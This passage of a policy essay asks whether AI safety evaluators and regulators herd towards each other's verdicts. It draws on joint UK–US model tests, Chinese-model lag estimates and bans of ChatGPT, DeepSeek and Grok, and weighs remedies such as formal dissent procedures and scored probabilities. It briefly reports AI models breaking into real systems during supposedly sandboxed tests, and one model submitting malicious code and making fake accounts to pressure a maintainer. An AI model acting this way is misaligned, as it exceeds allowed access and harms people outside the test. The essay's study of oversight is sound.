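Even a serious event may not become known unless the developer looks for it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Anthropic found three of these by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company found only in August while gathering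 transcripts for the independent evaluator METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. A body that had warned about that early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January would have waited seven months for this evidence to support its warning, and depended on the developer to find and disclose it.

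Safety bodies can also attract blame for their own tests. In the worst case from AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm followed. The model had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, a practice the institute has since ended. The incident provided evidence about the model but also embarrassed AISI, and a body worried only about its image might have preferred to say less. AISI published a report within weeks, though it might not have been able to keep the incident quiet, because people outside the institute had already been affected.

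### Rewards for alarm and independence

These bodies face other pressures besides fear of criticism. Leicht argues that evaluators gain from frightening results because these get attention in the media and on social media. A headline about a model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests is almost as useful to them as one about a model that misbehaves in half. Developers can benefit too, because a finding that their model is dangerously capable advertises its capability.

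If Leicht is right, evaluators might all exaggerate danger because each separately faces the same pressure, and outsiders could mistake this for herding. Fear of the same minister would push them all towards leniency in the same way. Competition for attention could also lead each evaluator to look for something more alarming than its rivals had found, which would be closer to anti-herding. Leicht argues from incentives and does not count exaggerated findings. He also attributes much of the problem to the media and commercial interests. His argument fits independent evaluators, who need public attention, better than a government centre that has stopped publishing.

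Safety bodies can also benefit from being independent. A company that wants to say it isn't the only judge of its own models needs a tester that people believe, and a tester that never found a fault would soon lose its value. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to ABC News, so at least one developer seems to want a stronger judge. The UK institute may have more room to disagree because it has a much larger budget and publishes under its own name. But while a body can gain credibility by sometimes disagreeing with developers, this gives it no particular reason to disagree with other safety bodies.

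### What insiders have described

No published interview or survey seems to have asked evaluators directly whether they felt pressure to agree with other safety bodies. Insiders have mostly described other problems. Reich worried that the public would come to treat the American institute as a safety certifier. Staff were "always at pains" to explain that they tested for only a narrow range of risks. This concern gave them a reason to limit their verdicts, but Reich did not say they had changed any to match another body's.

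The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, ABC News reports. Their request suggests some fear, but they were discussing who supervised the centre, not a suppressed test result.

The means of punishing a safety body are well documented, especially in the United States, where officials have removed a director, reportedly stopped public reports and changed whom staff answer to. The UK institute's dependence on voluntary access is also well documented. It is only an inference that these pressures lead testers to hide evidence, and it is a further inference that testers would hide it by following another safety body instead of pleasing a minister, a funder or a developer.

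## What AI safety bodies have decided so far

Herding might have occurred in two kinds of public decisions about AI. Since late 2024, government institutes and private evaluators have published findings on named AI models, though few models have had more than one evaluator. Since 2023, national authorities have restricted three chatbots, and other countries have had to decide whether to do the same.

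### The joint tests of 2024

In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes reported on the same named model for the first time, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was already on sale. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the work as parallel testing, because each institute ran its own tests. A month later the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which lists each institute's scores separately.

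The US and UK institutes got different results when they compared o1's hacking skills with those of other models. In the US institute's test of 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best of the other models solved 35 per cent. The UK institute used a different set of challenges, most of it private. At the "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best of the other models solved 46 per cent. The joint summary said that o1 was largely on a par with the others, apart from some extra skill in cryptography.

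That is a fair way to reconcile the two results. The American lead was four challenges out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences might be noise. Unlike the committees in Visser and Swank's model, the two institutes published their conflicting scores below their agreed summary, so there is no sign that either changed its findings to match the other's. Neither published first, although they could have compared results beforehand.

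The UK institute withheld its biology results for o1, so the public has only the American verdict on that subject.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

CAISI, the American centre, has published a series of reports on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It does this partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, as it explained in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. In its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI found each model strong but still behind the best American ones.

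That conclusion would suit the government that ordered the reports, so a second opinion is valuable. The UK's AISI published one in July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table compares AISI's estimates with CAISI's estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | UK estimate of the lag in hacking | American estimate of the lag in hacking | American estimate of the overall lag |
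|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months on short tasks; on a simulated network, it did worse than a model 7 months older | None given separately | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks; just under 7 months on simulated networks | About 4 months | About 6 months |

The UK institute's headline figure was a lag of four to seven months, and the American figure for DeepSeek was eight months. These don't necessarily conflict, because the American figure covers five subjects, including mathematics and natural science, while the UK figure covers only hacking. Both bodies matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

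The most likely explanation for that match is shared evidence. The Americans ran some of their tests on Inspect, the UK institute's software, and both bodies used the same few American models for comparison. Each also used hacking challenges of its own, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one body's result alone.

The published scores allow a rough check for herding. On one American set of hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent, and Opus 4.6 had solved 46 per cent a few months earlier. That gap is small enough to be chance, and the overall estimate also drew on other tests. So although calling the two models "similar" might look generous to GLM-5.2, it is weak evidence that the centre moved towards the UK's view.

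It isn't clear that either body decided first. The American report is dated 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July. The UK post mentions the planned release of the weights of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 16 July. Both bodies therefore seem to have finished in the second half of the month. By then they were working together on Kimi K3, so each could easily have known what the other had found.

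UK AISI and CAISI published the result of that work on 23 July 2026 as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It put Kimi K3 well below the best American models at hacking but above GLM-5.2. Unlike with o1, readers can't tell whether the two bodies disagreed, because the assessment credits the evaluations to both together, so it counts as one verdict. The Decoder noted that the result fits UK AISI's earlier estimate, but UK AISI contributed to both, so they aren't independent.

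These bodies have contradicted Chinese developers quite bluntly. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, but CAISI found that it matched one about eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

The American centre was probably right, since developers like to report the tests on which they do well. It had also committed to its tests before seeing DeepSeek's results. But it risked little by disagreeing with DeepSeek, which couldn't deny it access to a model that anyone can download. Officials in Washington were also unlikely to object. Contradicting OpenAI or Anthropic just as bluntly would be better evidence of the centre's independence.

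### One outside judge for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too dangerous for general release. The UK institute was the only body outside the United States with access, according to CEPA, and it published its findings within a week.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had access to them. The institute could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

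The institute knew Anthropic's opinion before it published its finding, but it also had its own test results, which supported the same conclusion. No other government body had published a verdict for it to follow. The institute did attach caveats to its finding, as a body afraid of being wrong alone might, but they describe real gaps in the tests, so they are weak evidence of that fear.

CEPA describes the institute's evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. But the institute had written that Mythos failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial network, and that this failure did not show how good or bad it was at such attacks. Unlike the judges in Scharfstein and Stein's model, a real institute may lose standing over a claim it never made, even if it words its verdict carefully.

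AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both simulated networks. The institute published this stronger result, and could do so without admitting a mistake because the model had changed.

In July, the American body CAISI published test scores for Mythos Preview as comparison figures in its report on GLM-5.2, but drew no conclusion about how dangerous the model was. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, by 71 to 66. These results fit reasonably well with the findings of the UK's AISI, which had called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested.

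### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its own models' hacking ability. It rates a model "Critical", the level above "High", if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model was Critical. In September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold.

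Two outside bodies have published findings that bear on this rating. One is Irregular, a private evaluator that worked with OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp rise in ability and a meaningful risk to real systems, but what Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The other is the UK institute, AISI. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests of both models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

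Irregular's remark about hardened targets could be understated disagreement with the rating, but Irregular did not say whether the model met OpenAI's threshold, and "fully hardened" may be a higher standard than OpenAI's. Much of Irregular's work involved individual pieces of real software and hardware, while the UK institute used a simulated company network built to good security standards, so both findings can be true. If Irregular had doubts about the rating, readers could not tell from its report whether it had softened them for a company that gave it access.

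The UK institute's agreement does not look like herding. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra had been public since September, so the institute certainly knew about it. But the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI launched that model and published its rating, and the institute's own results were strong. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the simulated network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute seems to have changed its view because of the results, as a body that follows its evidence should.

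This was still an easy case for the institute, because OpenAI had already given its own model the alarming rating and the institute didn't have to contradict anyone. The choice would have been harder if OpenAI had rated the model "High" and the institute's tests had suggested "Critical".

The public may rarely hear about such disagreements. According to CEPA, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. When developers fix what testers find, the two sides can honestly agree by the time anyone publishes.

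### Italy acts alone against ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a data leak on 20 March.

Every EU country applies the same privacy law, and most of these facts were public. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so each national authority could act without waiting for a lead regulator, but only Italy's blocked ChatGPT. Germany's federal commissioner said that a similar block was possible in principle, and France's authority looked into complaints. On 13 April, Spain's authority opened a preliminary investigation, and the EU's authorities set up a joint task force. The head of Ireland's authority, Helen Dixon,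 warned against rushing into bans that would not stand up. OpenAI restored the service in Italy on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

Italy's authority acted alone, with no earlier ban to copy, and the deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, criticized its decision as disproportionate. The authority may simply have had a lower threshold for acting than its peers, since it had already acted against the companion chatbot Replika in February.

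The other authorities' restraint is harder to interpret. They might have been herding towards inaction, or each might have decided separately that a ban was premature. Uneven blame could also have held them back, since millions of people would notice if a regulator took ChatGPT away, but few could trace a loss of privacy to a regulator that had left it alone. The task force gave every authority a way to respond without taking a position on its own. It also let them pool their expertise on a new technology, which is reason enough to set one up.

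### The bans on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app topped the download charts. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority gave the company 20 days to explain what it did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered a block.

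Other governments acted within days, but in different ways. On 31 January, Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state devices. Australia banned it from federal government devices on 4 February. After several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, the country's privacy regulator suspended new downloads on 15 February. It lifted the suspension on 28 April. France and Ireland sent DeepSeek questions but didn't block it. Berlin's data protection commissioner didn't ask Apple and Google to remove the app until late June.

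These governments shared much of the same evidence. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, and on 29 January security researchers at Wiz reported finding one of its databases open to anyone on the internet. Taiwan and Australia already had policies against Chinese technology in government, so they might have acted regardless of what Italy did.

Blame avoidance also fits the bans on using certain apps on official devices. Few voters mind if civil servants can't use a particular app, but a leak of government secrets through it would have been a scandal.

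The American centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, eight months after the first bans, so none of these governments was following its verdict. Most of them were judging where the company kept its data, which a technical test of the model's capabilities would not have shown.

### Three countries block Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Three countries, all in South-East Asia, blocked Grok.

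| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to report what it has done about the images |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | X says it will stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes |
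| By 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 21 and 23 January | The Philippines and then Malaysia lift their blocks |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block, with conditions |

Malaysia acted a day after its neighbour, but it may have been close to a decision anyway, because its regulator had already sent X formal notices that month and thought the replies inadequate. The Philippines looks more like a follower, because it acted after two neighbours had and after X had announced a remedy. But its officials could have doubted that the remedy would work, and nobody there is known to have made an admission like the one Magrini, the Italian medicines chief, made about the AstraZeneca vaccine.

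Scharfstein and Stein's model explains little about this case, because it depends on a judge suppressing private evidence, and here every government could see the same images. Britain, India and the EU chose a different response from Indonesia's without rejecting the evidence that persuaded it. An investigation also suits a regulator worried about criticism, since it lets the regulator show concern without taking a popular product away.

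### How many verdicts can be compared?

Researchers can test for herding only when two bodies have each reached a conclusion on the same question about the same model, and when the researchers know whether one body saw the other's conclusion before reaching its own. Published findings on AI models rarely meet both conditions.

| Model | Who published, and when | Separate conclusions on the same question? | Could one body read the other's verdict first? |
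|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | UK and US together, late 2024 | Separate tests, joint report | No, unless they shared drafts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK, April 2026; US, July 2026 | No, the US gave only scores | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US, May 2026; UK, July 2026 | No, the US judged overall ability and the UK hacking | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | UK and US, July 2026 | Yes | Unclear |
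| Kimi K3 | UK and US together, July 2026 | No, one joint verdict | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular, 2026; UK, December 2026 | No, only the UK commented on the rating | Probably |

GLM-5.2 seems to be the only model on which two government bodies have published fully separate conclusions about the same question. Counting the two joint tests of 2024, there are three roughly comparable cases. It is not clear in any of them that one body decided after seeing the other's verdict.

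Many more verdicts are unpublished. AISI studied more than 30 leading AI systems in about its first two years. Some time after AISI changed its name in February 2025, Raconteur counted only two models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which AISI had published performance tests. AISI had also reported on four unnamed language models in 2024. The unpublished findings may contain the disagreements, or they may be unremarkable. The American centre has reportedly stopped publishing, which leaves even less of its work on the public record.

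A longer run of agreement wouldn't prove much by itself. If two bodies were each right 90 per cent of the time and made independent errors, they would agree on 82 per cent of models and have a 14 per cent chance of agreeing ten times in a row without any herding. A better test would compare cases where the second body had seen the first one's verdict with cases where it hadn't. If seeing the verdict raised agreement from 70 to 90 per cent, researchers would need about 60 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. For a rise of 6 percentage points, roughly what Newham and Midjord found among the FDA's advisers, they would need about 600.

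The record contains no clear instance of herding among AI safety bodies, but it is too small to show that herding is absent. Even a small record could reveal a single case, as Magrini's remarks did by showing what one official believed when his country suspended a vaccine. A similar remark by a tester about an AI model would be equally good evidence, but none is public.

### Data that would settle the question

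The most useful data would be dated drafts. For each model, a safety body would need to record what it concluded before learning of another body's verdict, when it learned of that verdict, and what it published. Researchers could then see how often drafts moved towards the earlier verdict. They would also need to know which tests the two bodies had in common.

If one body's verdict moves toward another's, that alone could be a cascade. To rule that out, researchers would need the confidential staff assessments suggested earlier, from both before and after the staff saw the other body's verdict. Even then, if the verdict changed but the staff's estimates did not, someone above the staff could have changed it.

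Researchers would also have to know how much scores vary by chance. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on a public test of the ability to build attacks in CAISI's report, and 24 per cent on the same test in the joint report on Kimi K3. Without repeated runs, researchers could mistake a difference of that size for a disagreement between institutes, or a chance match for a copied verdict.

Some of this evidence may already be in government files. The reported halt to American publication in June 2026 reduced the centre's public audience, whereas the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision enlarged its committee's. If the centre's drafts and final verdicts from before and after June survive, someone with clearance could check whether they differed more or less from the UK institute's after the halt. The comparison would be rough, because the centre's leaders and the models also changed in the same months.

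## Rules that make dissent cheaper

Hiding early votes and publishing transcripts changed how experts behaved, and longer terms of office may have done so too. Other rules directly change what a dissenter stands to lose. Three have been used outside the laboratory: the American nuclear regulator's dissent procedures, an EU duty on scientific bodies to explain their disagreements, and a trial in India in which audited companies no longer chose their auditors. Weather services have long scored forecasters on their stated probabilities, though they learn the outcome far sooner than an AI safety body would. The support for paying experts after a failure, and for publishing only the number of their conflicts of interest, is purely theoretical.

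### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can formally object to a draft document by filing a "non-concurrence", or to a position the agency has already taken by filing a "differing professional opinion". A panel of colleagues usually reviews a differing professional opinion and makes a recommendation, then a senior manager decides, and the dissenter can appeal. The rules forbid reprisals for either kind of objection.

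A ban on reprisals removes only part of the penalty for dissent. In the earlier example, where every warning carried an extra penalty of 2 units for Institute B, an effective ban would lower B's threshold for warning from 92 to 77 per cent. B would still look just as foolish if it alone turned out to be wrong.

Staff rarely use the procedures. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years and had decided 24 of them. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten cases a year or fewer under both procedures combined, among thousands of decisions. Low use could mean that people are afraid to file or that they settle most disagreements informally. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) concluded that the number of filings doesn't measure success because it can rise or fall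 for good or bad reasons.

A formal objection can expose a real weakness. The NRC let the owner of the Palo Verde plant run a reactor while an emergency diesel generator was out of service, although it had refused a similar request from the DC Cook plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, a review panel found no discernible difference between the two requests and thought Palo Verde's risk evaluation had needed closer scrutiny. The group campaigns on nuclear safety, but here it was reporting the findings of the NRC's own panel.

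The evidence on retaliation is worrying but limited. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey of people who had filed non-concurrences. Of the respondents, 75 per cent reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work and 25 per cent thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views.

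Few people had ever filed, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, calculated from the percentages that about nine people had answered a parallel survey on differing professional opinions. In the 2016 round, 100 per cent reported negative consequences, but that may have been only one person.

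The NRC's own study of reprisals, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), adds some firmer evidence. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people's ratings had fallen just after they filed dissents, but could not show that filing was the reason. In a 2015 survey of all staff, about 62 per cent were willing to use the dissent procedures and about 15 per cent were not, and 82 per cent of the unwilling said they feared negative consequences. Yet the study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, and it suggests that people who suffer reprisals may be afraid to report those too.

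The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, although there was no significant change after 2009. Many other things changed at the agency between 1998 and 2015, so the dissent procedures may not have caused the increase.

Formal dissent can backfire by singling out the person who uses it. Filing a form puts her name to an accusation that her managers are wrong, and she can't quietly drop it as she could a doubt raised in conversation. The NRC accepts anonymous differing professional opinions, but an anonymous dissenter gets no credit for being right, and colleagues in a small team may guess who she is.

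The procedure also takes up the agency's time. Harrison found that dissenters mostly worried about whether the process worked, while the managers who ruled on their objections mostly worried about how much effort it took. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended ways of settling objections without escalating them, and Congress passed a law requiring the agency to match the effort to the safety importance of each case.

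In March 2026, the NRC set much shorter deadlines for handling staff dissent. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 working days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 working days, which the agency had not always met, to between 11 and 21. A quick answer may spare a dissenter months of conflict with her managers. It could also turn the review into a formality, especially because managers now use a screening tool to rank the importance of each objection, and the two sides often disagree about importance. The agency tried the new process in two cases, which took an average of 7.5 working days, but that average doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

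Congress may also be starting to read these objections. In September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) sent the NRC a letter asking for non-concurrences, among other records of its sweeping revision of nuclear rules. Managers may find it harder to punish dissenters whose objections senators are reading, but some staff might also start writing their objections for the senators.

These procedures protect an engineer who disagrees with her managers, but they don't directly protect an agency that disagrees with another. They could still help if B's managers followed A against their own testers' advice, because a dated record would preserve the testers' objection.

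### A duty to explain disagreements

Article 30 of the EU's food law, Regulation 178/2002, requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for early signs that its scientific opinions will differ from those of bodies doing similar work. If it finds any, it must contact the other body so that both have all the relevant information. If they still disagree on substance, and the other body belongs to the EU or a member state, the two must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it and the uncertainties in the data.

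In Scharfstein and Stein's model, disagreement is a sign that at least one of the bodies is poor at testing. In a joint explanation, the bodies can give the audience a more flattering reason, such as that they gave different weight to animal studies or that one of them wanted a larger margin of safety. The duty to explain jointly also makes disagreement a normal event with its own paperwork, so B looks less eccentric.

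Agencies can go through this process and still disagree, as they did over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings. In April 2023, EFSA cut the daily intake it considered tolerable to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times less than its previous limit. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment favoured a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new one, and the European Medicines Agency also objected to EFSA's approach. EFSA published a joint document with each of them, and no agency had to change its position.

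Before publication, though, the duty encourages agreement. Two bodies that discover a difference early can avoid the work and embarrassment of a joint document by bringing their positions closer together, and outsiders may never learn that they disagreed. Visser and Swank's committee members had the same reason to settle their differences in private. Early contact also lets each body see the other's view before committing to its own, which the FDA stopped its advisers from doing. Published disputes like the one over bisphenol A can't show how often bodies reach agreement this way.

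A version for AI safety bodies could keep the protection and remove most of the pressure by requiring each body to record a dated conclusion before the two talk. If either then changed its conclusion, the joint document would have to explain why. The rule would also need to cover foreign bodies, which the European rule does not. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and EFSA disagreed later that year. The two had no duty to write a joint explanation because the cancer agency belongs to the World Health Organization. The American and British AI institutes would have no such duty either, unless the rule covered foreign bodies.

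### Scoring stated probabilities

A body could state the probability that an AI model will cause a certain kind of harm, rather than declare the model "safe" or "dangerous", and its funders could score that number once they know what happened. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in which the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

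Suppose B puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent, but A has cleared the model and B is tempted to say 10 per cent. B's expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 if it reports 30 per cent, and 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25 if it reports 10 per cent. Reporting its real estimate always gives B the lowest expected penalty. B's penalty doesn't depend on A's score, so an error counts against B just as much when A has made the same one.

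Scoring does little to deter misreporting about serious accidents, because they are rare. The expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the difference between what B believes and what it says, which is 0.04 in this example. If B thought there was a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe and said zero, the expected penalty would be only 0.0004, which is too small to make any body defy a minister. Scores therefore suit questions that come up often and have quick answers, such as whether another tester will get the model to complete a certain attack within six months. They don't work for a warning that stops a release, because nobody learns what would have happened without it.

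In Mattozzi and Nakaguma's experiment, a larger reward for correct votes made informed members more honest, which provides some indirect support. But if a ministry gave all its money to the body with the best score, each body would have a reason to exaggerate its differences from the others, as forecasters do in winner-takes-all contests. Bodies might also choose easy questions unless someone else set them.

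### Protection after a failure

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an adviser who chooses between a risky project and a safe option that reveals nothing. The expert in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of excessive caution faces much the same choice. The organisation always carries out a risky project if the adviser recommends it, and no one, including the adviser, knows how able she is. She wants the organisation to do well but also wants to look competent, so she turns down some projects worth trying.

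Lukyanov and colleagues show that paying an adviser after a failure is a cheaper way to encourage her to recommend a project than paying her a bonus for success. The organisation needs to influence only an adviser who is close to undecided. Much more confident advisers would recommend the project anyway, and because their projects usually succeed, they would collect most of the success bonuses.

In the numerical example, an adviser who is only just willing to recommend the risky project is 50.8 per cent confident that it will succeed. To raise her expected pay by one unit, the organisation must offer about 2.03 units after a failure or 1.97 after a success. But advisers who recommend risky projects are 62.9 per cent confident on average, so only 37.1 per cent of these projects fail. The expected cost per recommendation is therefore 0.75 units for failure pay and 1.24 for success pay, which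 makes failure pay 39 per cent cheaper. This saving doesn't depend on the adviser disliking risk.

The organisation should never remove all the excess caution. In the example, the ideal adviser would recommend any project with at least a 50 per cent chance of success, while an adviser without special payments requires 52.5 per cent. The best policy lowers her threshold to 50.8 per cent. A project with exactly a 50 per cent chance is only just worth doing, so the organisation loses almost nothing by missing a few like it and saves money on payments.

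The result depends on several assumptions. The payments come on top of a fixed salary, and the organisation must keep its promise to pay. The adviser doesn't have to work to gather evidence, so the model can't show whether protection would make her careless. If she already knew how able she was, she might instead be biased towards too much risk.

For a regulator that can block releases, clearing an AI model is the risky recommendation, so the rule would protect the regulator if a model it had cleared hurt people. That might end excessive caution, but few ministers would want to defend the rule, and it would not encourage warnings.

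The argument about cost could be more useful for a body that can only publish. In the earlier example of lopsided blame, B's funders could lower its threshold for warning from 77 to 50 per cent by cutting the blame for a lone false alarm by 7 units or raising the credit for a lone correct warning by 7. If B were on average 75 per cent sure when it warned, the funders would give up an average of 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 units per warning by cutting the blame, and 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 by raising the credit.

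This kind of protection need not be a cash payment. Lukyanov and colleagues mention guarantees of continued employment and reviews that ask whether a decision was reasonable when the adviser made it. A safety body's equivalent might be a budget fixed for several years. But smaller penalties for false alarms also encourage bodies with nothing to report to issue warnings. In Trueman's model, for example, the poor institutes would warn more often if they faced smaller penalties for mistakes.

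### Publishing a count of conflicts

Disclosing an expert's conflict of interest can give her an excuse. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) study a panel of experts. Each expert leans towards one answer, perhaps because of who funds her, and is privately worse off if she reports against that leaning. The experts submit sealed reports at the same time. Their names and verdicts then become public, and the truth eventually does too. The three rules differ only in what an auditor reveals about the leanings: each expert's by name, nothing, or only how many experts lean each way.

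Suppose an expert funded by a developer wrongly clears its AI model. If the audience knows about the funding, it will attribute the verdict to it and learn little about her ability, so the mistake does her reputation little harm. If experts' leanings are secret, she has no such excuse. If the audience knows only how many experts lean each way, it still can't excuse any particular expert, but it can compare that count with the verdicts. For example, if 30 of 50 experts lean towards "safe" and only 29 say "safe", at least one of the 30 must have gone against her leaning.

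The ratio 1:4:5 compares incentives when the panel is very large and almost every expert repeats her leaning whatever she finds. If a small share of experts start to follow their evidence, others gain some reputation by doing the same. For the same small share, this gain is four times as large when leanings are secret as when the auditor names them, and five times as large when the auditor publishes the count. The formula in the paper gives these values for smaller panels:

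| Experts on the panel | Leanings named | Leanings secret | Count only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Very many | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Publishing the vote count gives panel members a stronger incentive to dissent than secrecy does only on panels of ten or more. AI models rarely have more than two outside judges, and with two, secrecy gives more than twice the incentive that publishing the count does.

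The differences also shrink as experts become more honest. Suppose half the experts are able, and able experts are right 90 per cent of the time while the others are right 60 per cent of the time. If half of those whose evidence contradicts their leaning report it, doing so raises an expert's expected reputation by 0.08 when leanings are secret and by 0.034 when the auditor names them, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. If everyone reports honestly, the gain is 0.20 under all three rules. Even where the count makes some honesty possible, the panel can remain in complete conformity.

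The count does have an advantage over secrecy. If experts are equally honest under either rule, outsiders learn as much about the AI model from the count as from a full list of who leans which way. But the count doesn't keep individual leanings private if people already know them. It's public knowledge which government runs each AI institute, and it's often easy to find out who funds an independent evaluator.

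The model is also only partly about herding. Sealed reports already prevent the experts from copying one another, as simultaneous voting did at the FDA. The count addresses a different problem, experts saying what their funders or employers want to hear, which is closer to blame avoidance.

### Who assigns the evaluator

If a public body assigned verifiers to AI developers, instead of letting developers choose their own, a verifier would not lose its next customer by being strict. Developers could also no longer shop around, which in the earlier example with five verifiers would cut a dangerous model's chance of approval from 41 to 10 per cent.

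Pollution control provides good field evidence for this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial of 473 industrial plants, run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

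The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to assignment alone. Technicians could also check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, but it is harder to check whether an AI model would behave well in a situation its testers never tried.

Assignment also shifts power from developers to whoever assigns the verifiers. Verifiers may then worry about displeasing the official who chooses their next job, and the removal of the American centre's director shows how exposed such bodies can be. If the official preferred verifiers whose verdicts matched everybody else's, verifiers would have a new reason to herd. Drawing lots among qualified verifiers, as in Gujarat, would avoid this, but someone would still have to decide who qualified, and very few might qualify to judge the most advanced AI models.

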